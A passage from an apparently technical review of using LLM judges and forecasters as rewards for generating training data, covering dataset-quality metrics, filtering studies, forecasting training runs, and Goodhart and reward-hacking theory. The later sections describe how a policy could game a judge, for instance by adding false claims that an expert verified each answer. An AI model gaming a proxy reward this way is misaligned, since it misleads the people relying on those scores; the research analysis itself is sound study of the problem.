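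A more basic difficulty is that the best dataset for one model may not be the best for another, which limits any judge that gives each dataset a single score for all models. The team ranked the same datasets by the performance of Qwen2.5 and of Qwen3, and compared the two rankings. If two rankings have a correlation of ρ with each other, no single score can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with both.

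| Domain | Correlation between the two rankings | Highest correlation one score can have with both |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Programming | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| General | −0.32 | 0.58 |

In maths, a judge without information about the model being trained can do almost as well as one that has it, but in general instruction-following, even a perfect judge without that information could not do well for both models. The comparison covers only the top datasets in each domain, whose results are close, so chance differences between runs probably account for some of the disagreement between models. But some datasets help one model and harm another. LIMO, a very small maths dataset designed for efficiency, lowered Llama's maths performance, and the team suggests that weaker models need more repetition to learn reliably.

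In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast with data that LLMs had written. They gave twelve systems the same finance textbooks to turn into questions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each result together with a general instruction dataset. Compared with training on the general dataset alone, adding the finance data improved Llama in all twelve cases but Qwen in only two. The dataset written by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 raised Llama's finance score from 15.1 to 28.9 and lowered Qwen's from 57.8 to 41.9.

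Most of the agents had instructions to produce accurate, varied and self-contained items grounded in the textbooks, which are much the same qualities a judge would look for. Even so, all twelve systems lowered Llama's average in both maths and science. Liang and colleagues conclude that a quality score based on the text would not have revealed this, though they did not score these datasets to check.

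They did test 18 data metrics on other datasets, with 8 to 14 candidates in each of six domains, using three base models. None of the existing metrics was reliable across domains, and some reversed direction from one model or domain to another. The most successful was their own, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), which measures how far the embeddings of a sample of each dataset lie from those of a trusted dataset in the same domain. It doesn't assess correctness. Its average correlation with performance was 0.86 in maths, 0.72 in science and 0.77 in medicine, but the correlation was weak in finance and law.

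The high figures are partly due to the choice of candidates. The maths pool contains three maths datasets and seven on other subjects, so a metric can do well just by recognising maths. Suppose models trained on the three maths datasets average 60% and models trained on the other seven average 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. A metric that outputs 1 for maths and 0 for everything else would have a correlation of 0.94 with performance, but it would be useless for choosing between two maths datasets. GRPO requires something closer to that choice, because it compares eight recipes for the same task.

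### Errors in the measured performance

These studies treat the trained model's benchmark score as the truth, but that score can be wrong. The OpenDataArena team traced where the datasets came from and found test questions in some of them. One popular maths collection, Big-Math-RL-Verified, includes Omni-MATH, which is one of the team's benchmarks. A model trained on such data may get a high score because it has memorised answers. If a judge gave the dataset a modest score, the mismatch would lower the correlation and make the judge look less accurate.

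Test settings can also determine whether a dataset appears to help. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a limit of either 192 or 768 tokens per answer. The base models needed the longer limit to finish their reasoning, and they scored much higher with it. The fine-tuned models gave short answers and scored the same under both limits. Fine-tuning therefore appeared to help at 192 tokens and hurt at 768. In a study of many datasets, a tight limit would favour those that teach brief answers, regardless of what else they teach.

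Still, someone who has already paid for hundreds of training runs can use the results directly instead of a proxy. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) used the OpenDataArena leaderboard to decide how to build two new datasets, which outperformed strong open alternatives on several base models. But GRPO needs far more rewards than this approach can supply.

### A more accurate judge can produce worse training data

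*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the judge that scored best on a test of judging was not the best one for labelling training data. The case involves preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A model can learn from such pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

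They compared several judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can pick out the better response. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Qwen3 235B, the LLM judge they eventually used. But when they used the reward model's scores to label the pairs, the fine-tuned models became significantly worse. Chen and colleagues compared their judge with a version of the same reward model, among others.

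This observation comes from early experiments that helped Melikidze and colleagues choose a judge, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, and it doesn't establish why the reward model failed. But it shows that a judge's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't always match the value of its labels for training, even though Melikidze and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 as highly correlated with downstream performance in general.

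Their main experiment suggests a possible reason. They kept the prompts fixed and varied how they chose each pair from responses by 30 LLMs. They used each dataset both to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a new reward model. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the model before training.

| How the pair was chosen | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the new reward model |
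|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Two responses that both seem good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| The judge's best and worst | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| One from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing two good responses was worse than choosing at random. The model learns from the difference between the responses, and two good ones may hardly differ. The last method used no judge and treated the large model's response as better. It produced the best fine-tuned model and by far the worst reward model. Much of its advantage came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and it did considerably worse with two alternatives to DPO.

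Averaging individual scores is also a problem for the question-and-answer items in a DataChef recipe, although the numbers from preference pairs don't apply to them. A judge that scored every response accurately would give the set of good pairs the highest average, and that set was among the worst to train on.

### How strictly to filter

Fine-tuning studies usually use a score to rank whole datasets. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training an LLM, researchers use scores to filter individual web documents. They can raise the minimum score for keeping a document, which gives some idea of what happens when people rely on a score more heavily.

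Filtering training data with an LLM can improve the resulting model. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *How to train data-efficient LLMs*, developed Ask-LLM, which prompts an LLM to assess how informative each document would be as training material. They compared 22 ways of selecting text from C4, a collection of 364 million web documents, in 220 pretraining runs. They trained models with 60 million or 800 million parameters and kept the number of training tokens fixed. Models trained on Ask-LLM's selection outperformed those trained on the full collection, even when the filter kept only 10% of it. Selecting only for variety often matched the full collection but did not consistently beat it. Google later used a variant of Ask-LLM to help select data for its Gemma 3 models.

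For a single training run, scoring the data can take almost as much compute as the filter saves. Scoring all of C4 took about 10 accelerator-hours with one of the larger judges, and training the 800-million-parameter model took 24. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that the filter allows 44% less training with no loss of performance. The total would then be 0.56 × 24 + 10 = 23.4 hours, compared with 24 without the filter. The saving grows when later training runs reuse the scores.

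To avoid running an LLM on every document, developers often have it rate a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The web dataset FineWeb-Edu was filtered with a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used the same rating prompt but a different method to select 172 billion tokens, and trained Gemma 3 models on them from scratch. These models did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. They also did better than models trained with FineWeb-Edu's method, but the two methods used different LLMs for the ratings, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the method or the LLM.

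Other filters don't use LLM ratings. DataComp-LM is a benchmark that compares ways of preparing pretraining text by the performance of the models trained on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the benchmark's reference dataset relies on fastText, a simple text classifier. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) compares differently filtered versions of the FineWeb collection. On reading comprehension, models trained on the original version averaged 46.0, those trained on the FineWeb-Edu version 46.8, and those trained on the version named after DataComp-LM's filter 48.2. The paper's own method, which selects documents jointly instead of one at a time, reached 48.8. The LLM ratings behind FineWeb-Edu gave no obvious advantage on reading comprehension, though a filter for educational text might do better on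 tests of knowledge.

Filtering training data too strictly can make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained GPT-like models on web text that had passed a simple quality classifier, and varied the share of documents that the classifier discarded. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao kept the amount of text after filtering constant, so the accuracy fell because the highest-scoring documents were worse to train on than a broader selection, not because the models had less data. Gao suspected a form of Goodhart's law, in which the classifier's score was only partly related to quality and a stricter filter increasingly selected for whatever else raised the score.

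*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) helps explain why moderate filtering works. The classifiers used for filtering learn to distinguish a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary web text. The paper found that they help mainly by removing documents typical of the large set, rather than by selecting text that resembles the good set. In some experiments, the filtered text was better to train on than the good set itself. The paper also found that training on high-scoring text did not speed up learning on lower-scoring text, although genuinely better data might be expected to do so.

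If this also applies to LLM judges, a judge's score will be most useful for detecting obviously bad data, such as broken items and refusals, and less useful for choosing between two acceptable datasets. In reinforcement learning, the score would then guide the policy well early on, when many recipes are poor, and less well later.

Even removing bad documents may not always be worthwhile. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* trained models, the largest with at least a billion parameters, on an unfiltered web collection and several filtered versions. With longer training and larger models, the unfiltered collection eventually beat every filtered one. Filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often, while a large model can apparently still learn something from poor documents. How strictly to filter therefore depends on the model's size and the amount of compute,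 which a document's score doesn't take into account.

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so errors in them may matter more, but not every error does damage. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* cites work in which low or moderate noise in step-by-step reasoning data left performance largely intact. DataChef's judge gives 0 to any item with a wrong answer, which may be too harsh when the solution to a hard problem goes wrong only in the last step.

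### Choosing a dataset and making one

The evidence so far supports using a judge to choose among existing datasets. Suppose a researcher has eight candidate datasets, can do only one full training run, and uses a judge whose scores correlate with performance at 0.59. Under the normal approximation, the dataset the judge scores highest will on average be 0.84 standard deviations better than a random choice. Training on all eight and keeping the best would gain 1.42 standard deviations, so the judge provides 59% of that gain with one-eighth of the training runs.

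A policy in reinforcement learning writes new datasets, and a measure that correlates well with performance across existing datasets may not do so across new ones. For example, response length had a correlation of 0.81 with maths performance in OpenDataArena, compared with 0.59 for DataChef's judge on its maths task. The two figures come from different datasets and different types of correlation, but judged by correlation alone, length would seem to be the better reward.

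Few people would use a token count as the reward, because a policy could score highly by repeating the same step hundreds of times. The existing datasets with long responses mostly contained detailed solutions, so the correlation did not reveal this problem. An LLM judge is much harder to exploit than a token count, and DataChef's judge rejects text that repeats in a loop. But the correlation could also fail to reveal any weaknesses in the judge if none of the datasets compared exploits them.

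## Asking LLMs to forecast the result of a training run

An average of quality labels doesn't reflect how large a training set is, how many duplicates it contains or which model will be trained on it. A forecaster, an LLM that predicts an experiment's result from a description and usually the code, can take all of this into account. Most studies that check such forecasts against real runs use small machine learning problems rather than data recipes, because runs on small problems take minutes or hours and researchers can do hundreds of them.

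### How accurate the forecasts are

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past competitions on the data science site Kaggle. The tasks include predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. For each task, they started with a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. An LLM proposed four changes to the program, then two more to each of the four resulting versions, making 12 changes. The same LLM wrote the code for each change, and the researchers ran the changed program for at most 15 minutes to measure its new score. Three LLMs each did this on all eight tasks, which gave 288 changes, of which 269 were usable.

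Half of the prompts asked for ideas that would improve the score, and half asked for plausible ideas that would make it worse, so that the collection would contain both.

Bansal and colleagues gave five LLMs the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code changes, and asked them to predict the new score. Because a change of 0.01 means something different for taxi fares in dollars than for a score between 0 and 1, they divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on the same task. The main measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the real results explain. Its square root is the correlation between forecast and result.

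| Forecaster | R² | Correlation | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 69% |

Under a normal approximation, a judge with a correlation of 0.70 would pick the better of two random ideas about 75% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.36 would do so about 62% of the time. DataChef's judge, with a mean correlation of 0.59, would rank just below GPT-6 Astra, though it scored datasets rather than code changes.

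The last column is less impressive than it looks, because some ideas were requested to improve the score and others to worsen it. When asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, as did 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. When asked for ideas that would worsen it, 15%, 15% and 27% improved it instead. Someone who knew only what each prompt had asked for could have guessed the direction correctly up to 74% of the time, more often than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 did. The forecasters did not see those prompts, but they may have recognised some ideas as weak. Candidates from a policy that always tries to do well would probably be more alike and harder to rank.

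Accuracy also varies widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts have an R² of 0.81 on a task with tabular data and 0.02 on identifying leaves. Opus 5.5's R² ranges from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. If GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were the reward, GRPO's advantages would be as large on the leaf task as on the tabular task, even though the leaf scores would be almost random.

The figures for single tasks are rough, because each task has at most 36 ideas and one idea can change a task's figure a lot. In one task, the program predicts which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known, which probably leaks the answer because only a successful request has a giver. The score rose by 2.75σ. If the average change on this task is near zero, that one idea accounts for about a fifth of the variance.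 Opus 5.5 forecast a rise of 2.96σ for it, and Kimi K3 forecast a fall of 0.54σ.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed for the other two models. The three strongest models were less accurate when the code changes were left out, and adding a description of the data helped only Opus 5.5.

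A forecaster might also favour its own ideas, which would be a problem in reinforcement learning if the same model were both policy and forecaster. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. The average difference was 0.01σ (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), so any self-preference is very small.

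Each idea had only one training run, so some of the variation in the results is training noise, and nobody knows how high an R² a perfect forecaster could reach.

### What a slope below 1 does to a reward

The slope in the table comes from fitting a straight line to the forecasts as a function of the real changes. Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61, so it forecast about 1.2σ on average for ideas that improved the score by 2σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes.

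A well-calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1, because the largest real changes are partly due to chance or to details that nobody could foresee. If forecasts of any given size are right on average, the slope equals R², but all five slopes in the table are higher than that. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average real change for each 1σ of forecast change, which is 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80σ for Opus 5.5 and 0.62σ for Kimi K3. The forecasts are too low for ideas that turn out very well but too high for ideas that the model expects to do very well, and the second error matters more to anyone who chooses ideas by their forecasts.

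If either error scales every forecast by the same factor, the candidates' ranking and GRPO advantages stay the same, as they do under a fixed correction of a judge's labels. In the version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, forecasts at 60% of the real gains shrink the advantages to 60% of what they should be.

The ranking can change when the slope differs between kinds of ideas. Suppose a new model architecture would gain 1.0σ and a cleaner dataset 0.6σ. If the forecaster predicts 40% of the first gain and 80% of the second, the forecasts are 0.40σ and 0.48σ, and the worse idea ranks first. The slope also matters when an agent compares a forecast with a measured score, or decides whether the predicted gain is worth the compute.

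### Choosing the better of two programs

Many researchers ask an LLM only which of two candidates will do better. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, chose this approach after finding in early experiments that LLMs were unreliable at forecasting scores. But off-the-shelf models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing when *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested them on pairs of research ideas.

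Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with complete programs in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They collected 895 programs that LLM agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, and paired programs for the same task to get 18,438 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the program with the better test score 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and always choosing the more complex program gives 50.8%. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores (scores on data held out from training) picks the winner only 72.2% of the time, because a program that does well on validation data may do worse on the final test.

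The forecasters also received a written report on the data, which might mention that only 8.5% of the examples belong to one class. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% when the report was added. Accuracy was 56.8% with a report on the wrong data, so the improvement came from the report's content and not just from a longer prompt. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 55.9%.

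Choosing from more candidates was harder. With five programs to rank, the model put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. GRPO needs this kind of ranking, and DataChef's groups have eight candidates.

Foster and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 pairs from other tasks and found somewhat higher accuracy, between 64.7% and 67.4%. They also gave the models earlier programs from the same search, with their scores, which may have helped.

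### Training the forecaster on past runs

All of these forecasters are prompted general-purpose LLMs. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs. ForeCritic reads the task and both programs, then outputs the probability that each will win, without written reasoning. The paper calls this kind of model a World Reward Model.

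*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 logged runs from 17 tasks. The model predicts what a program will print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. More than half of the logged programs crashed, so it often has to predict failures.

| What the model predicts | Best prompted model | Trained model | Trained model in a harder test |
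|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two programs (ForeCritic) | 61.5% | 79.4% | 71.5%, both programs new |
| Printed output (MLE-World) | 41.1% | 77.9% | 53.3%, new tasks |
| Validation score within 5% (MLE-World) | 18.6% | 78.1% | – |

Training clearly helps, since ForeCritic was right only 54.5% of the time before seeing the 5,000 pairs. But some of the improvement comes from familiarity with the test material. Each of the 895 programs in the corpus appears in about 11 training pairs on average, so the model can learn that a particular program is good. When both programs were new, accuracy fell to 71.5%, though the tasks were still familiar. On another collection of programs, ForeCritic scored 70.3% and a prompted DeepSeek model scored 63.7%, but with only 182 judgments the difference could be due to chance.

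MLE-World's 78.1% for the validation score needs a similar correction. A baseline that used only the most common result for each task came within 5% of the real score 55.2% of the time. More than half of MLE-World's lead over the prompted model could therefore come from knowing which scores are normal for a task, which doesn't help rank two programs on the same task. On three tasks absent from its training, MLE-World predicted the printed output correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model, a lead of 11 points instead of 37.

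The prompt can also include results from earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on pretraining, fine-tuning and running language models, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours. Across five settings, showing Claude Opus 5 earlier experiments from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between its forecasts and the results from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the model reached 0.89 at its lowest reasoning effort with past results, compared with 0.65 at its highest effort without them. Experiments from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

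Training a forecaster on many past runs does not always make it more accurate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested forecasters by showing them the first 20% of a training run and asking them to predict the rest. A small model trained on public runs matched the best LLM at predicting loss curves. But it was worse at predicting rewards in reinforcement learning than a baseline that repeated the last observed value, and training it on more public runs made those predictions even worse.

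Lee and colleagues prove a limit on what a forecaster can gain by predicting a run in detail. The predicted run comes entirely from the task and the code the forecaster has already read, so it contains no new evidence. The best possible decision based on a predicted run is therefore no better than the best possible decision made directly from the code. The theorem doesn't establish which method works better for an actual LLM, and reasoning did help both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Opus 5.5 use what they had read.

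They also construct a case where predicting the whole log leads to the wrong choice. Program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 only 30%. Each log also contains ten yes-or-no entries unrelated to success, which read "yes" 10% of the time for program 1 and 90% for program 2. If a model must describe each log with a single rate, it estimates (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 11 = 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so it always picks the worse program. Real LLMs are much more flexible, but Ko and colleagues found that their model recovered 89.5% of scores, up from 84.3%, when it predicted the error type and the score as separate fields.

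A short trial run provides new evidence. When Foster and colleagues let an agent run small pilot experiments before choosing, its accuracy on their pairs was 78.5% with five minutes and 84.0% with four hours.

### Forecasting first and running second

Even the trained forecasters are wrong too often to replace real runs entirely, so most agents use them to decide what to run. ForeAgent, the system built by Zheng and colleagues, works in three steps:

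1. An LLM writes ten candidate improvements to the current program.
2. The forecaster compares them in pairs, and eliminates the loser only if its confidence is at least 0.7.
3. The agent runs the top candidate, and the real score guides the rest of the search.

On five science tasks, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time that an agent without forecasts needed. The share of human contestants it outperformed also rose by 6%.

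Ko and colleagues replace some of the runs with forecasts. Their agent runs a chosen program if MLE-World's confidence is low or if the program has the best predicted score so far, and otherwise continues with the predicted output. The second condition is important because forecasts that are much too high tend to end up at the top of the list, where they are most likely to mislead the search. Skipping the other runs cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40%. The agent's average position on the leaderboards was the 45th percentile without forecasts and between the 48th and the 55th with the five search methods that used them, although the differences between methods were mostly within the noise.

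Lee and colleagues also had two agents run only the final program, plus any repairs it needed. The agents finished 4.4 and 7.5 times faster, and their average scores were within 0.01 of the original averages. Those averages combine metrics with different units, including some where lower is better, and rest on one run per task, so real losses might not show up in them. With a weaker forecaster that was right on only 56% of pairs, the average scores of all three agents they tested fell, in one case from 0.616 to 0.484. A forecaster slightly better than chance may therefore be worse than none if it replaces the runs that would have corrected its errors.

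Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidates at each step and run only one. Choosing it at random gave an average score of 0.684, using a prompted forecaster gave 0.711, and using a forecaster with pilot experiments gave 0.729. Running all 15 and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, not counting the extra time. The prompted forecaster therefore achieved about 42% of the improvement over random choice that came from running all 15, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%.

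Forecasts can become less reliable as a search goes on. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had LLMs compare proposed changes to machine learning code. The LLMs judged each pair in both orders, and only consistent answers counted. Early in a search, 82.8% of these answers were right, but once three or more changes had succeeded, only 56.9% were. The later comparisons may have been harder, since the obvious improvements were already in place. The share of pairs with consistent answers rose from 76% to 85%, so consistency did not reveal the drop in accuracy. Showing the LLMs the results of similar earlier attempts brought accuracy back to 83.5%.

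In all of these experiments, the LLMs that wrote the candidates had fixed weights and did not learn from the forecasts. The measured accuracy therefore applies to ideas that an LLM writes when it is trying to improve a program, or in half of Bansal and colleagues' cases to worsen one. If the forecaster overrates a kind of change that is rare among 269 ideas, R² will barely reflect the error, but a policy trained to earn high forecasts could learn to propose that change often. An agent that runs its top candidate soon discovers such a mistake. When the forecast is the training reward, as in Yang and colleagues' system, the policy's weights change before anyone runs the program.

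## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

The simplest way to use a proxy is to score several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. How well this works is easy to calculate if scores and true results are jointly normal, so that both follow a bell curve and the average true result rises linearly with the score. When both are measured in standard deviations from their means, candidates with score s have an average true result of r × s, where r is the correlation between scores and true results.

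The highest score among 32 candidates is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With DataChef's mean correlation of 0.59, the top-scoring candidate's true result is on average 0.59 × 2.07 = 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. Training a model on each of the 32 and keeping the best would give an average result 2.07 standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen one | Its average true result |
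|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.87 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the chosen candidate's true result by more, but that true result never gets worse on average. With 32 candidates, the chosen one is still worse than an average candidate about 8% of the time.

Optimisation can do harm on average only if one of this model's assumptions fails. Either true results start to fall once the score passes a certain point, or the policy produces candidates for which the old relationship no longer holds.

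Judge scores that run from 0 to 1 cannot fit the normal model exactly. If the candidates average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a perfect score is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. As the policy approaches that ceiling, more candidates tie near 1.0, and the score no longer separates the good ones from the bad.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect. The simplest is *regressional*, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The top recipe of 32 probably scored highly partly because it got a lucky sample of 100 items, and partly because the judge happened to pass some wrong answers. This is the case in the table above where the real gain is smaller than the proxy suggests, but using the proxy does no harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type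 as apparently the easiest to overcome, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. With a correlation of 0.59, we should expect 59% of the apparent lead to be real.

In the *extremal* type, optimisation pushes the score beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Suppose a recipe with score s gives a benchmark result of 10 + 150s − 100s². Five existing datasets with scores from 0.2 to 0.6 would have results between 36 and 64, and the correlation between score and result would be 0.99. A straight line fitted to them predicts a result of 94 at a perfect score. The actual result would be 60, lower than the peak of 66 at a score of 0.75. A curve like this could arise if the early gains in score came from removing broken items and the last ones from writing every item to the same safe template.

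The *causal* type arises when the score and the result rise together without one causing the other. Existing datasets with few wrong answers may come from careful authors, who also choose instructive questions. A policy can reduce the share of wrong answers differently, for instance by deleting every item on which two LLMs disagree. That raises the score but doesn't make the remaining questions more instructive.

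Medical statisticians call a harmful version of this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker associated with good health but harms the patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. The drug was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, which were associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased that risk.

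*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how this can happen: a treatment may have a direct effect on survival in addition to the effect that passes through the marker. The same arithmetic applies to a recipe:

total effect = effect through the score + direct effect

Suppose deleting the disputed items raises a recipe's score from 0.70 to 0.90, and having fewer wrong answers adds 4 benchmark points. If the deleted items were mostly hard problems that the model needed, and losing them removes 7 points, the benchmark result falls by 3 points overall. Researchers cannot detect this from a correlation across existing datasets. They would have to change a recipe the way the policy does, then compare the change in score with the change in benchmark result.

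In the *adversarial* type, an agent with its own goal acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this type the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A data script could add a sentence to every item falsely stating that an expert has verified the answer, and this might raise the judge's scores. The policy doesn't need to intend deception, because GRPO reinforces whatever earned a high reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true reward changes under optimisation. It described its models as too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

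### Almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy reward is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

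An example with three scripts shows why the condition is so strict.

| Script | Judge's score | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 60 |
| B | 0.70 | 50 |
| C | 0.60 | 40 |

The judge ranks the scripts correctly, but its average scores can still rank policies wrongly. A policy that writes A 45% of the time and C 55% of the time has an average score of 0.735 and an average result of 49. A policy that always writes B has a lower score, 0.70, but a better result, 50. To rule out such reversals, B's score would have to be exactly 0.75, so that scores rise in a straight line with results.

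This theorem applies to an LLM judge almost unchanged, because the policy samples its scripts at random and the proof holds whether or not the reward is bounded. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies there is a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, but training adjusts the policy's probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite set.

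A proxy counts as hackable even if the only two policies it ranks wrongly differ by one benchmark point and are never reached in training, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. They conclude that one has to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

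### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy too hard lowers the true reward. In small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, they paired a random true reward with proxies at varying distances from it. In 19.3% of their 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They had rescaled both rewards to run from 0 to 1, so a bounded score does not prevent the effect. The 19.3% rate is weak evidence about LLM judges, since nobody designed these proxies to be good ones.

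Training on a proxy reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, and this has a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

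For example, suppose a script divides its effort between checking answers (c) and finding varied sources (v), with c + v at most 1. The true reward is c + 2v, but the judge undervalues variety, so the proxy is 2c + v.

| Stage | c | v | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All the effort is in use | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Highest proxy reward | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

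While there is spare effort, training increases both checking (c) and variety (v). Once that effort is used up, training can increase checking only by reducing variety, and the true reward falls from 1.4 to 1.0.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. It stops training once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy drops below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the example, the angle is 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6. Along the boundary, the proxy rises at only 32% of its original rate, so the rule stops training at the second row, where the true reward is highest.

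In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have kept rising. If the true reward in the example had been identical to the proxy, stopping would have lost 0.4 out of a possible 2.0.

The value of θ for an LLM judge is unknown. If a correlation of 0.59 translated directly into an angle, it would be about 54 degrees, and training would have to stop once the rate of gain fell below 81% of its maximum. But the confidence intervals for four of DataChef's six tasks include negative correlations, which correspond to angles above 90 degrees, where no amount of training is safe. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection. The calculation also requires the frequency of every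 possible action, which can only be estimated from samples when the policy writes whole scripts.

### Rare outputs with very large errors

Many reinforcement learning systems, including DataChef, use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the proxy is presumably more accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly with its size than any exponential curve.

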